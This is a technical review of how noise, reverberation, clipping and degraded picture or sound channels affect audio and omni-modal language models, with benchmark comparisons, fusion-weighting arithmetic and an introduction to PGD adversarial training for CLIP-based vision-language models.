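Steady rain has power at nearly all frequencies and times, so it masks faint sounds throughout the spectrogram. Typing comes in bursts. If keystrokes fill a tenth of the time, they must be 10 dB louder than rain to reach the same average power, but they leave nine tenths of the spectrogram's columns clean, and a model can often infer a masked syllable from its neighbours. Background voices use the same frequency bands as the wanted speech and have a similar rhythm. Any one column contains little information about which energy belongs to which speaker, and an encoder trained to turn voices into words may pick up the wrong voice.

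Zhang and colleagues explain the results of their benchmark, RSA-Bench, in much the same way. They mixed noise from four scenes into recordings for six tasks and tested 11 models. The classroom scene has a ticking clock, typing, coughing and drinking, and the pasture has cows, dogs, hens and sheep. The weather scene combines rain, wind, thunder and wind chimes, and the outdoor one has children playing, birds, a stream and footsteps on grass. With three noise sources at once, the medians over the 11 models were:

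| | No noise | Classroom | Pasture | Weather | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate (WER) | 3.9% | 18.4% | 36.6% | 46.5% | 61.6% |
| Spoken arithmetic, correct | 75% | 47% | 22% | 13% | 6% |

The order fits the explanation but is weak evidence for it, because Zhang and colleagues did not test the sounds one by one. The outdoor scene contains a stream, which is about as steady as rain. Bleating sheep are arguably more like a voice than rain is, yet the pasture scene did less harm than the weather scene. The scenes may also differ in loudness. If the software really left the scaling factor at 1, each noise kept the volume of its original recording, and a clock or a sip of water is usually quieter than a stream.

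*Balancing ASR and diarization in end-to-end LLMs for multi-talker speech recognition* (2026) provides more direct evidence about voices. A model trained on overlapping speech tended to write strings of "yes" and similar words wherever people talked over one another, even after the researchers deleted such words from the training transcripts. They think this happens because distant voices in these passages are often unintelligible even to people, so the model can detect that someone is talking but can't identify the words. They responded by excluding the words with the highest training error from the training objective. Rain would be unlikely to cause this particular failure, since it gives no sign of a second speaker.

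### Echo, clipping and telephone lines

Reverberation smears the end of each vowel into the quiet gap where the next consonant should be, which does more harm than the same energy spread evenly. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) describes a test in which software silences a spoken number, and notes that an echo can carry part of the number's sound past the silenced stretch. In the paper's experiments, noise at 10 dB barely changed the overall word error rate, while strong reverberation raised it for some models.

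Clipping happens when a sound is too loud for the recorder or file format, which then cuts off the peaks:

y(n) = max(−1, min(1, x(n)))

Clipping flattens the peaks of a waveform, which creates frequencies that were not in the original. A pure tone at 200 Hz, for instance, gains energy at 600 and 1,000 Hz. Clipping a vowel can therefore add energy to the higher bands where the consonants are. RSA-Bench clips its mixtures this way, so its scores with four sources may reflect some clipping damage as well as masking.

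A traditional telephone line takes 8,000 samples per second, so it cannot carry frequencies above 4,000 Hz, where much of the difference between f and s lies. It then rounds each sample coarsely. *ufakzeka-kulak* (2026) reports that telephone quality raised a small Turkish speech recogniser's word error rate (WER) by 3.7 to 4.9 percentage points on three test sets. The Opus codec, common in internet calls, raised WER by 5.2 to 8.0 points at 6,000 bits per second but only 0.4 to 1.4 points at 12,000, so moderate compression does little harm, as with JPEG.

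Room noise seems to degrade performance more than telephone-quality audio does. In *AegisVox* (2026), a system for processing clinical conversations, room noise at 12 dB lowered the score for preserving the order of events by 12 points. Telephone quality lowered it by 3 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Noise can also change which model performs best. In *TeleASR-Amharic* (2026), OmniASR-LLM-7B beat a specialised Amharic recogniser on clean studio speech, with a word error rate (WER) of 31.6% against 40.5%. In ambient room noise, the specialised model had a WER of 42.7%, while the OmniASR models ranged from 64.2% to 89.7%.

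### Six tasks, one to four noises

RSA-Bench, published in January 2026, is the broadest test of what noise does to different tasks. These are the results for Qwen3-Omni in the outdoor scene, where lower is better in the first row and higher in the others:

| Noise sources | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription (WER) | 1.7% | 5.7% | 48.4% | 259.6% | 557.2% |
| Spoken arithmetic | 91% | 63% | 40% | 18% | 5% |
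| Following spoken instructions | 82.6 | 70.2 | 58.4 | 41.4 | 17.8 |
| Spoken question answering | 81.0 | 80.8 | 81.0 | 75.7 | 73.5 |
| Emotion of the speaker | 47.2 | 34.1 | 33.6 | 33.4 | 34.1 |
| Gender of the speaker | 95.9 | 92.5 | 91.3 | 88.4 | 88.9 |

The last four rows are marks from 0 to 100 that another language model, GPT-4o-mini, gave by comparing each answer with a reference.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models keep much of their perception under noise while their reasoning collapses. They count transcription, emotion recognition and gender recognition as perception, and arithmetic, question answering and instruction following as reasoning. Arithmetic and gender recognition fit that conclusion very well, but the other tasks fit it badly. One outdoor noise source lowered the emotion score by an average of 20 points across the 11 models, but lowered the question-answering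 score by less than 2. With four sources, the losses were 25.5 and 14.5 points. Transcription broke down completely, even though it involves little or no reasoning.

Dependence on exact words explains more of the pattern. One sample problem asks for 660 minus 458, and a model that mishears any part of either number gets it wrong however well it subtracts. One outdoor noise source lowered the share of words that Qwen3-Omni transcribed correctly from 98.3% to 94.3%, so each word was about 96% as likely to be transcribed correctly as before. "660 minus 458" takes about eight words to say, and "33.4 minus 32.56", from another sample problem, takes ten. If the model must hear every one of those words correctly, accuracy should fall from 91% to roughly 60–65%, and the measured accuracy was 63%.

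The close match is partly luck. The transcription and arithmetic tests use different recordings, errors tend to cluster, and the arithmetic scores appear to come from only 100 problems. Still, with one noise source, misheard words could explain the whole loss in arithmetic accuracy, even if noise doesn't disturb the reasoning itself. A better test would give the language model its own transcript of the noisy audio as text, then check whether correcting the words restores its accuracy.

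Question answering tolerates more errors, because a long passage repeats and rephrases its main facts. Some questions don't even need the passage. One sample asks whose English translation of the Bible was influenced by Luther's, which a language model may know from its training. RSA-Bench has no test without audio, the equivalent of the no-image test for vision-language models, so we can't tell how much of the 73.5 that Qwen3-Omni still scored with four noise sources depended on the audio.

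The need to hear exact words doesn't explain the results on emotion. Adding one sound source from the quiet classroom scene lowered Qwen2-Audio's emotion score from 51.5 to 37.5, and adding three more lowered it only to 33.7. Masking should grow with the noise, so a large drop followed by a small one suggests another cause. Models may infer emotion partly from the background, since one sample answer called an added bird sound whimsical. A difference in prompts or scoring between the clean and noisy runs could also produce this pattern. The scoring rules also give zero to replies such as "cannot decide", so an answer that the tone of voice is inaudible scores the same as a made-up emotion.

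Some of the clean results are implausible too. On undamaged audiobook recordings, six of the models have a WER below 4%, but Qwen2.5-Omni has 23.3%, Qwen-Omni-Turbo 23.8% and GPT-4o-Audio 50.0%. Yet GPT-4o-Audio got 93% of the spoken arithmetic right, more than any other model, which it could hardly have done if it misrecognized half of all words. It probably added remarks to its transcripts or formatted them in a way that the scoring counted as errors. (The paper lists GPT-4o-mini instead, so it isn't certain which model this was.) The WER figures for these three models are poor evidence of how well they recognize speech, with or without noise.

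### Transcripts with more errors than words

To reach a WER of 557%, Qwen3-Omni must have written far more words than the speakers said. Zhang and colleagues show two ways this happened. In one, the model starts transcribing a sentence about industry correctly, then repeats "works" until its output ends. In the other, the speaker reads "Why fades the lotus of the water", and the model replies with a remark about the flower as a metaphor for the shortness of beauty, which gives a WER of 229%.

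A few such cases can dominate an average. If a model transcribes a 20-word clip as one word repeated 1,000 times, it makes at least 980 insertions, for a WER of at least 4,900%. If it did this on one clip in ten and transcribed the others perfectly, its average WER would still be about 490%, assuming clips of equal length. Qwen3-Omni's results seem to show this effect. With two outdoor sources, its WER was 48%, compared with 20% for Step-Audio 2, but it solved 40% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 26%, so it evidently still recognized more of the numbers.

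The repetition loops probably start when the audio carries little information about the words. The model then relies more on the words it has already written, and a repeated word makes another repetition more likely. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) provides some support. It blanked out 30% of the audio and counted the words that models inserted, though missing audio is a different kind of damage from added noise. Whisper-small, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, inserted 51,797 words, 86% of them in repetition loops. The larger Whisper-large-v3 inserted 10,365, with 35% in loops. Wav2Vec2, which has no language model, mostly produced strings that resembled the sounds, and loops made up less than 2% of its insertions.

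The same paper links loops to how strongly a model compresses the sound before passing it to the language model. About half of the insertions from Granite-Speech, which compresses heavily, were repetitions, compared with under 4% for Qwen3, which compresses little. The link is plausible, but these models differ in many other ways, and comparing so few of them cannot isolate the effect of compression.

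Fluent inventions are more dangerous than loops because they look like real transcripts and are harder to spot. Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, treat fluent inventions as one possible result of a broader failure, in which the sound no longer adequately guides the text. They disturbed a late processing stage in two recognisers and got garbled or repetitive output, but no fluent inventions among 354 judged outputs. So losing the sound's guidance is not enough to produce fluent inventions, at least in those two models. A strong language model may also be needed, though this experiment did not test that.

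Recognisers built on large language models have some failures that older ones could hardly have. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) lists unrequested translation and following a spoken instruction instead of transcribing it, alongside repetition and the loss of long passages. *AHELM* (2025), a comparison of 14 audio-language models, found that dedicated speech recognisers were more accurate and more robust to environmental noise. A simple system that passed a recogniser's transcript to GPT-4o came sixth out of 17 overall. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may have narrowed.

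### Stable judgements at 1 dB

Manakul, Gan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Audio Judge* that models such as GPT-4o-Audio resist noise strongly, which seems to contradict the findings above. They had GPT-4o-Audio listen to two spoken replies to the same request and decide which had the better content, or whether they tied. They then added white noise until it was nearly as strong as the speech, at an SNR of 1 dB. The model kept 85% of its verdicts where it had originally preferred the reply that people chose, 93% where it had preferred the other reply, and 73% of its ties. Random verdicts would have matched the originals about a third of the time.

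The task explains much of the difference from RSA-Bench. Comparing two answers requires only a general impression of each, which a model can form from several sentences even if it misses some words, whereas mishearing one digit can make an arithmetic answer wrong. The same contrast appears within RSA-Bench, where four outdoor noise sources reduced GPT-4o-Audio's arithmetic accuracy from 93% to 3% but its question-answering score only from 86.6 to 79.2. *EchoDistill* (2026) reports an intermediate drop under severe noise, from 76.6% to 59.3% accuracy on questions about audio.

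White noise is also comparatively mild. Its power is spread evenly over all frequencies, so in a recording that reaches 8,000 Hz, only an eighth of it lies below 1,000 Hz, where voiced speech is strongest. The signal-to-noise ratio there is therefore closer to 10 dB than 1 dB. The noise of children playing would have much more of its power in that range.

An unchanged verdict can also be wrong. Manakul and colleagues found that GPT-4o-Audio favours longer replies when people rate two replies as equal, and that it tends to prefer whichever reply comes first. Noise doesn't hide the length or order of the replies, so some of the 85% of verdicts that stayed the same may come from these biases, which would persist even if the words were inaudible. Agreement with human ratings under noise would be a better test.

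### Can models tell that a recording is damaged?

A model that recognised a bad recording could ask the speaker to repeat the sentence. *MRMAD* (Li, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether models can perceive such damage. The benchmark has 8,400 multiple-choice questions on speech, music and other sounds, with nine kinds of damage including background noise, echo, MP3 compression and packet loss, which causes the short gaps in a poor internet call. Models had to name the damage after hearing a clean copy, say which of two clips was worse, or rank three clips.

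| | Name the damage | Compare two clips | Rank three clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Best open model on each task | 36.6% | 60.7% | 33.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.2% | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Untrained listeners | 80.6% | 94.0% | 87.5% |
| Audio experts | 98.6% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

Most of the 18 models scored close to chance at naming the type of damage, even though that task used only the strongest level. GPT-Audio-1.5 named the right type 28% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the non-expert listeners at naming the damage and comparing two clips, but did worse at ranking three. The human scores are approximate because they come from three experts and three non-experts, who each answered 168 of the questions after a short training session.

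To find the cause, Li and colleagues replaced the clean copy with noise or left it out. Most models' scores barely changed, so the models had made little use of the comparison. Li and colleagues then compared the vectors that reach the language model for clean and damaged versions of the same clip. In SALMONN, an open model from 2023, the two stayed very similar even when the damage was strong, while in Qwen2.5-Omni they became less similar as the damage grew. Some encoders therefore seem to remove most of the evidence of damage before it reaches the language model.

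SALMONN is among the least robust models in RSA-Bench, with a WER of 509% under four outdoor noise sources, even though the similarity between its clean and noisy vectors could be an advantage. A recogniser should ideally produce the same vectors for a sentence with or without rain, but, as with CLIP's picture embeddings, a high average similarity can hide small changes that matter for the answer. SALMONN's vectors may contain too little trace of the noise for the language model to detect it, but enough distortion to cause errors in the words.

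### Voice agents in late 2026

Two tests from September 2026 cover more recent commercial models. *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) had voice agents phone a simulated customer and write down exactly one or more details, such as a name, address or medication. The agents were Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Grok Voice, and OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 at two reasoning settings. Each of the 200 tasks had three versions: a regular one, one with interruptions, and a noisy one with background noise at 10 dB, muffling and short dropouts. The agents passed all three versions on only 14% to 41% of the tasks, while an agent that received the same conversations as text passed every task.

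Noise explains only some of the failures. When instructed to spell out and confirm every detail, GPT Realtime 2 at its highest reasoning setting got 103 tasks right in all three runs of the regular version. When the noisy and interrupted versions replaced two of those runs, it got 77 right in all three. The number of tasks it failed at least once therefore rose from 97 without the added disturbances to 123 with them.

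Without the strict instructions, the agents got dates right in all three versions 60% of the time, but medications only 2% of the time. Dates follow a fixed pattern that rules out most mishearings, while drug names offer few clues for correcting them. RSA-Bench showed the same dependence on exact words. The agents could have compensated by checking more often in noise, but only Grok did.

Xiong, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MSI-Bench*, varied the noise more finely. In 96 English conversations, a person talking in the background gave the fact the model needed while others spoke in the foreground. The background voice was set at seven levels, from 8 dB louder than the foreground speech to 8 dB quieter. People recovered the fact in 98.5% of cases at the loudest level and 15.5% at the quietest. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model at this task, went from 62.5% to 15.6%. The gap between people and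 the model was widest when the voice was easy to hear, since almost nobody could hear the fact at the quietest level.

Xiong and colleagues also counted how often a model that missed the fact acknowledged not hearing it. GPT Realtime 2.1 did so in 42% to 56% of its misses across all voice levels. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 44% of its misses at the loudest level but only 6% at the quietest. Out of 96 conversations, Gemini gave about 20 unsupported answers when the voice was loud and 76 when it was nearly inaudible.

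## When picture and sound are degraded separately or together

Often only the picture or only the sound is degraded. Traffic noise does not hide a speaker's lips, which lip-reading models such as AV-HuBERT use, and a dark room does not muffle voices. A model that receives both picture and sound could then rely on whichever is intact. Whether it does depends on how it combines them and whether it can detect which one is degraded.

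### How models combine picture and sound

The simplest method scores the possible answers from each channel separately and averages the scores:

f(x) = w_v · f_v(picture) + w_a · f_a(sound)

UAVM, an audio-visual classifier from 2022, works this way with equal weights. CAV-MAE, from 2023, joins the channels earlier. It puts the picture vectors and the sound vectors in a single list and passes the list through a joint encoder, where each vector i becomes a weighted average over the whole list:

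z(i) = Σ a(i, j) · v(j), summed over all vectors j

a(i, j) = exp(q(i) · k(j) / √d) / Σ exp(q(i) · k(m) / √d), summed over all vectors m

Learned matrices compute a query q, a key k and a value v from each vector, and d is the dimension of q. Attention from picture vectors to sound vectors, or the reverse, is called cross-attention. Omni-modal language models do much the same, but also include vectors for the words of the question.

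UAVM's weights are fixed, whereas attention weights depend on the input, so a joint encoder could in principle give less weight to a noisy channel. But noise also changes the queries and keys that determine the attention weights, so the noisy channel won't necessarily get less weight.

### When two channels are worse than one

Suppose a model estimates the distance of a car from a picture and from the sound of its engine. The two errors are independent and average zero, with a variance of 1 for the picture and 4 for the sound. If the weights add up to 1, the combined estimate has

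variance = w_v² · σ_v² + w_a² · σ_a²

which is smallest when each weight is proportional to 1/σ², the inverse of that channel's variance. Here that means 0.8 for the picture and 0.2 for the sound. Now let blur raise the picture's variance to 9:

| | Weight on the picture | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp picture and sound | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Sound alone | 0 | 4.00 |
| Blurred picture and sound, old weights | 0.80 | 5.92 |
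| Blurred picture and sound, new weights | 0.31 | 2.77 |

Even a badly blurred picture improves the estimate a little if the weights are right. With the old weights, however, combining picture and sound gives a worse estimate than sound alone once the picture's variance passes 6. If damage raises both variances ninefold, the old weights are still the best, but the combined variance rises to 7.2.

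The same thing happens with real data. *Provable Dynamic Fusion for Low-Quality Multimodal Data* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested sentiment classification on social media posts with text and pictures. On clean posts, a fixed-weight average of the two was right 76.9% of the time and text alone 75.6%. Under moderate noise, the average fell to 63.5% and text alone to 69.5%. Under the strongest noise, the average was again more accurate, at 55.2% against 47.4%, because the text was badly damaged too. On two sets of indoor scenes with colour and depth images, the average beat colour or depth alone at every noise level, so fixed weights are not always harmful.

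Their theory explains what better weights would have to do. The upper bound they derive for a weighted average's expected error contains the term

Σ Cov(w_m, ℓ_m), summed over the channels m

where ℓ_m is the loss that channel m alone would incur on an example. Fixed weights make this term zero. Weights that fall as a channel's loss rises make it negative, which lowers the bound. (A lower bound on paper does not guarantee a lower error in practice.) Their own method reduces a channel's weight when its scores are spread evenly over the possible answers, and it reached 73.9% on the posts under moderate noise, ahead of text alone.

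The loss is hard to know without the right answer. The reliability of a channel also changes from one scene to the next. *Multimodal Fusion on Low-quality Data* (2024) gives the example of colour cameras, which are less informative than thermal ones in low light. Recent omni-modal models don't seem to have solved this. In *AVI-Bench* (2026), when one channel was enough for a task, most models scored higher with the other removed.

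### Damage to both channels at once

Rain, wind and crowds affect pictures and sound together. *AVROBUSTBENCH* (Maharana, Kushwaha and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this case, with 15 kinds of paired damage at five severities each. "Rain" draws drops on the video and adds a recording of a downpour, "wind" combines motion blur with gusts, and "interference" tilts the frames and silences up to half of the sound. For added noise, the signal-to-noise ratio falls from 40 dB at the mildest severity to 0 dB at the strongest.

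They applied the damage to the test clips of four datasets. AudioSet and VGGSound contain short clips of hundreds of kinds of events, Kinetics-Sounds covers 32 human actions, and Epic-Kitchens has long first-person videos of cooking. At the highest severity, average accuracy on two of them was:

| | VGGSound: clean / damaged | Kinetics-Sounds: clean / damaged |
|---|---|---|
| UAVM | 65.8% / 27.4% | 78.1% / 48.1% |
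| CAV-MAE | 65.5% / 35.5% | 88.1% / 58.2% |
| EquiAV | 61.9% / 33.8% | 86.0% / 63.7% |
| ImageBind | 28.2% / 10.3% | 52.5% / 26.8% |
| VideoLLaMA-2 | 55.8% / 33.8% | 76.4% / 45.9% |

VideoLLaMA-2, the only one of these models that answers through a language model, lost about as much performance as the specialised classifiers. On AudioSet, CAV-MAE's mean average precision, a ranking score, fell from 49.9 to 32.0. On Epic-Kitchens, the better of two models dropped from 77.1% to 66.6% for verbs and from 67.3% to 49.4% for nouns.

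Robustness declined steadily as severity rose, except under interference, where it levelled off. Interference reduced CAV-MAE's accuracy on VGGSound the least, to 54.9%, while compression reduced it to 17.3%. The compression was extreme, since its strongest setting rounds the sound's frequency components to four levels. Thirty volunteers still recognised 89% of a sample of 30 damaged clips, but the comparison favours the volunteers because they chose from 20 labels and CAV-MAE chose from 309.

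Maharana and colleagues also damaged one channel at a time. The losses for CAV-MAE, in percentage points, were:

| | Picture only | Sound only | Sum of the two | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGSound | 9.5 | 15.0 | 24.5 | 30.0 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | 12.6 | 7.1 | 19.7 | 30.0 |

Degrading picture and sound together hurt performance more than the two separate losses combined, as expected if either channel alone is often sufficient. Suppose each channel independently misses 10% of clean clips and 50% of damaged ones, and the model fails only when both miss. Its error rate is 1% on clean clips, 5% with one channel damaged and 25% with both. Damaging one channel adds 4 points and damaging both adds 24, because an intact channel compensates for most of the harm to the other. Tests that degrade only one channel can therefore make a model look safer than it is in a real storm, which can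 degrade both.

### Adapting the model while it runs

Maharana and colleagues propose a partial remedy, AV2C, which adjusts the joint encoder during use without any labels. For each batch of clips, it changes the matrices behind q, k and v to reduce the entropy of the model's predictions:

H = −Σ p(c) · log p(c), summed over the classes c

Low entropy means the model puts most of its probability on a few classes. AV2C ignores clips whose prediction entropy H exceeds a threshold H₁ and weights the others by exp(H₁ − H), so it learns most from low-entropy predictions. It also skips clips whose predictions resemble the recent average.

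On VGGSound, AV2C raised accuracy from 35.5% to 44.1% when picture and sound were both degraded, recovering 8.5 of the 30 points lost. On Kinetics-Sounds it recovered 4.2 of the 30 points lost, the same as an earlier method called READ. Most of the gain on VGGSound seems to come from choosing clips on which the model is confident. EATA, an older method that also favours these clips but adjusts only the normalisation layers, reached 43.0%. With TENT, which learns from every clip, accuracy fell to 19.1%.

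These figures come from runs that restarted from the original model for each kind of damage. When the damage changed without a restart, as it would outdoors, AV2C still reached 42.3% on VGGSound, while TENT fell to 0.4%. With only the picture damaged, however, AV2C lowered accuracy on VGGSound from 56.0% to 55.2%. Minimising entropy also rewards confidence whether or not the prediction is right, so it may make the remaining errors harder to notice.

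### When an answer needs every channel

Degrading picture and sound together does not always reduce accuracy by more than the sum of the separate losses. For example, a question may require one fact from the picture and another from the sound. If a model recovers each fact independently, 90% of the time from clean input and 50% of the time from degraded input, its accuracy is 81% with both channels clean, 45% with one degraded and 25% with both degraded. Degrading both lowers accuracy by 56 percentage points, less than the 72-point sum of the separate losses.

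Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report this second pattern in *Modality Fault Lines*. They tested 14 omni-modal models on 273 questions, selected so that at least two of text, picture and sound contributed evidence, and studied joint damage in detail for four of the models. In all 16 combinations of model and damaged channels, the average loss from damaging the channels together was smaller than the sum of the losses from damaging each one separately, though five of the differences could be due to chance.

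The selection of questions could explain the contrast with AVRobustBench, but some of the scores are hard to believe. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 75.5% with heavily shuffled words, 73.6% with heavy visual noise and 83.9% with both, almost equal to its clean score of 84.2%. Kang and colleagues attribute some apparent gains to their filter, which removed clips that people could no longer interpret and so left the easier ones. But the filter removed only about 2% of the noisy pictures, too few to account for a ten-point gain, so the results are weak evidence about how the two kinds of damage combine.

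### Knowing when not to answer

A model that cannot determine which channel is reliable could decline to answer. Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026), in *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, tested ten omni-modal models on this with contradictory inputs rather than blurred or noisy ones. Each of their 255 questions concerns an object or event, such as a guitar or a barking dog, that a video, a recording and a written description all present. They replaced the content of some channels with that of other objects. Each question appears in all eight combinations of intact and replaced channels, once with real clips and once with AI-generated clips, for a total of 4,080 items. The options are the right answer, three answers that would be right for other objects, and a refusal to answer.

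The table gives the percentage of refusals on the generated clips when models answered directly:

| Channels replaced | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' judgement | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 97.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 7.5 | 18.2 | 43.8 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct | 3.9 | 10.5 | 28.5 | 63.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 1.2 | 5.5 | 20.0 | 59.6 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 14.9 |

Al Nazi and colleagues conclude that models abstain too often when two channels are replaced and too rarely when all three are. The second finding is solid, but the first depends on what counts as sufficient evidence. With two channels replaced, the video might show a dog, the recording contain a bell and the description concern a guitar, with nothing to indicate which was the original. The annotators had a key listing the answer for every object, and presumably the original object's answer was usually the only one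 of these among the options. Refusing to answer because the three channels disagree is arguably sensible. When Al Nazi and colleagues removed the options, the accuracy of two Qwen3-Omni models with two channels replaced fell from about 66% to 6%.

Models also weighted the channels badly. They averaged 79.6% with only the description intact, 68.7% with only the video, and 36.4% with only the recording. People recognised the objects almost equally well from each channel, at 93% to 95%.

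The models' confidence fell far too little when all three channels were replaced, still averaging between 61% and 100% depending on the model and prompt. Al Nazi and colleagues measured confidence as the probability that a model assigns to its chosen option. Because refusal was one of the options, a model could be justifiably confident in refusing, but Gemini 2.5 averaged 97% confidence on the generated clips and was right in 60% of cases.

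Asking models to reason step by step lowered the abstention calibration error for eight of the ten. This error is the gap between the model's refusal rate and the annotators', averaged over the four columns of the table. The average improvement was less than a point. Gemini 2.0 improved from 21.1 to 19.5 because it refused less often with one or two channels replaced, even though its correct refusals fell from 81% to 51% with all three replaced.

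Step-by-step reasoning also raised the confidence of most models to nearly 100%. Part of this increase may come from how confidence was measured, because once a model has written an argument for option B, the letter B is almost certain to follow, however weak the argument.

Kang and colleagues degraded the inputs instead of swapping them, and asked models to state their confidence as low, medium or high. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 11.5% of its wrong answers with high confidence on clean inputs and 28.0% when text, picture and sound were all degraded. For MiniCPM-o 4.5, the share rose from 23.4% to 35.2%. Confident errors therefore also occur when inputs don't contradict each other, and in newer models.

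### Training with a channel missing

Modality dropout removes an input channel at random during training so that a model cannot depend on it. *Training Strategies for Modality Dropout Resilient Multi-Modal Target Speaker Extraction* (2025) applies a simple version to a model that picks one person's voice out of a mixture using a video and a voice sample. The model receives both aids in a third of training cases, only the video in another third, and only the voice sample in the rest. Zeros replace whichever aid is missing.

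Other versions change what replaces a missing channel or when channels are dropped. *Learning Contrastive Multimodal Fusion with Improved Modality Dropout for Disease Detection* (2025) replaces the zeros with learned vectors and trains on every combination of channels at each step instead of dropping channels at random. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) lists a special mask token as another way to mark a missing channel.

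In all of these, the model learns to use each channel by itself, and it receives a clear signal when the other is missing. Natural noise gives no such signal. In the car example, a model trained with modality dropout could learn to put all the weight on the sound when the picture is missing, and 0.8 on the picture when both are present. A blurred picture is still present, so the model could keep the weight at 0.8 and end up with a variance of 5.92. Using the sound alone, which it had also learned to do, would give a variance of 4.

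Removing only part of a channel comes closer to real faults. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (2026) blanks out one or two continuous stretches, usually 10% to 60% of a channel, and trains the model to give the same output as for the complete input. This resembles a call cutting out, but not traffic noise in the background. The training also removes every channel in 1% of the altered examples, which teaches the model a default prediction for when it has no evidence. Teaching it to refuse instead would require examples in which refusal is correct.

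UAVM offers some indirect evidence on the limits of modality dropout. Maharana and colleagues trained their Kinetics-Sounds version on only the picture or only the sound at each step, an extreme form of dropout. When picture and sound were both degraded, it kept 62% of its clean accuracy, compared with 66% for CAV-MAE and 74% for EquiAV. On AudioSet, however, UAVM kept slightly more than CAV-MAE, 67% against 64%. The models also differ in architecture and pretraining, so a fair test would train the same model with and without dropout, then blur the picture instead of removing it.

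## How adversarial training is done on vision-language models

Adversarial training prepares a model for the most harmful small change to an image, rather than for a missing image as modality dropout does. The most harmful change depends on the model's current weights, so the training software has to recompute it each time it uses an image.

### The min-max objective

Write f for the model, θ for its weights, x for a picture, y for the right answer, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Adversarial training looks for the weights that achieve

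min over θ of the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

where δ is the perturbation and no entry of it may exceed the budget ε in size. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on whatever the attack produced. The methods for vision-language models differ mainly in what L measures and which weights they allow to change.

A model with only two inputs is enough to show both parts. Suppose its weights are (2, −1) and it answers "yes" when the weighted sum is positive. For the input (0.5, 0.3) the score is 2 × 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the answer is "yes". An attacker who may change each input by up to 0.25 should lower the first, because its weight is positive, and raise the second, because its weight is negative. The input becomes (0.25, 0.55), the score falls by 0.75 to −0.05, and the answer flips. For any linear score,

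largest drop = ε · Σ |wᵢ|, summed over the inputs

If "yes" was right, a training step should raise the score. The gradient of a linear score with respect to its weights is the input itself, so the step adds some multiple of the input to the weights. With a multiple of 1, training on the clean input and training on the attacked input give:

| | Clean score | Score after the worst change |
|---|---|---|
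| Original weights (2, −1) | 0.70 | −0.05 |
| After a step on the clean input: (2.5, −0.7) | 1.04 | 0.24 |
| After a step on the attacked input: (2.25, −0.45) | 0.99 | 0.32 |

Either step fixes the error in this case, but the adversarial step leaves a larger margin under attack and a smaller one on the clean input. The same trade-off occurs in real models on a larger scale.

The gap between an attack and random noise grows with the number of inputs. If d inputs all have the same weight w, changing each by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by ε · d · w. If each input instead moves up or down by ε at random, most of the shifts cancel, and the typical total (its standard deviation) is ε · √d · w. The attack is therefore √d times as strong as random noise of the same size. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, it is about 388 times as strong.

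That ratio is an upper limit, because unequal weights reduce it. Real networks aren't linear, but they are often close to linear over changes this small. Random noise within the same budget would therefore almost never produce a change like the attacker's, so training only on such noise does little to prepare a model for attacks.

### Projected gradient descent

In a deep network, nobody can read the worst change directly from the weights. The usual search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

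1. Start with a δ of zero, or with small random values.
2. Compute the gradient g, which gives the effect of each pixel value on the loss.
3. Move every value one step of size α in the direction that raises the loss: δ ← δ + α · sign(g).
4. Cut back any entry of δ that exceeds ε, and keep the picture's brightness between 0 and 1. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 K times, then update the model's weights using the final picture.

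Step 3 uses only the sign of the gradient because the budget applies to each value separately. As in the linear example, it helps to move even an unimportant pixel as far as the budget allows. A linear model needs only one step because its gradient is the same everywhere, but a network's gradient changes as the picture changes. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) took ten steps of 1/255 within a budget of 2/255 or 4/255. A pixel can reach the larger limit in four steps, and the other six allow it to move back if its gradient changes sign.

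PGD finds a harmful perturbation but not necessarily the worst one, so the loss that training minimises may be lower than the true maximum. If the search is too weak, the model can do well in training and still fail against a more thorough attack. A more thorough search needs more computation, because every step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. The weight update requires another pair, so training with K steps takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training.

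### Hardening the image encoder

The first methods for vision-language models changed only CLIP's image encoder. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two open vision-language models, used that encoder without altering its weights, so a more robust copy could replace it in either model without further training.

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, proposed text-guided contrastive adversarial training, or TeCoA. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, CLIP's text encoder turns a sentence such as "A photo of a dog" into a vector t_k. If φ is the image encoder and y the right class, the loss is

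L = −log( exp(s_y) / Σ exp(s_k) ), summed over all classes k

s_k = cos(φ(x + δ), t_k)

PGD moves the picture's vector away from the right sentence and towards the wrong ones, and the weight update, which changes only φ, pulls it back. Mao and colleagues used two attack steps with a budget of 1/255 and made ten passes through ImageNet. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that Schlarmann and colleagues later got better results from TeCoA with ten steps and two passes, which is the same total number of attack steps.

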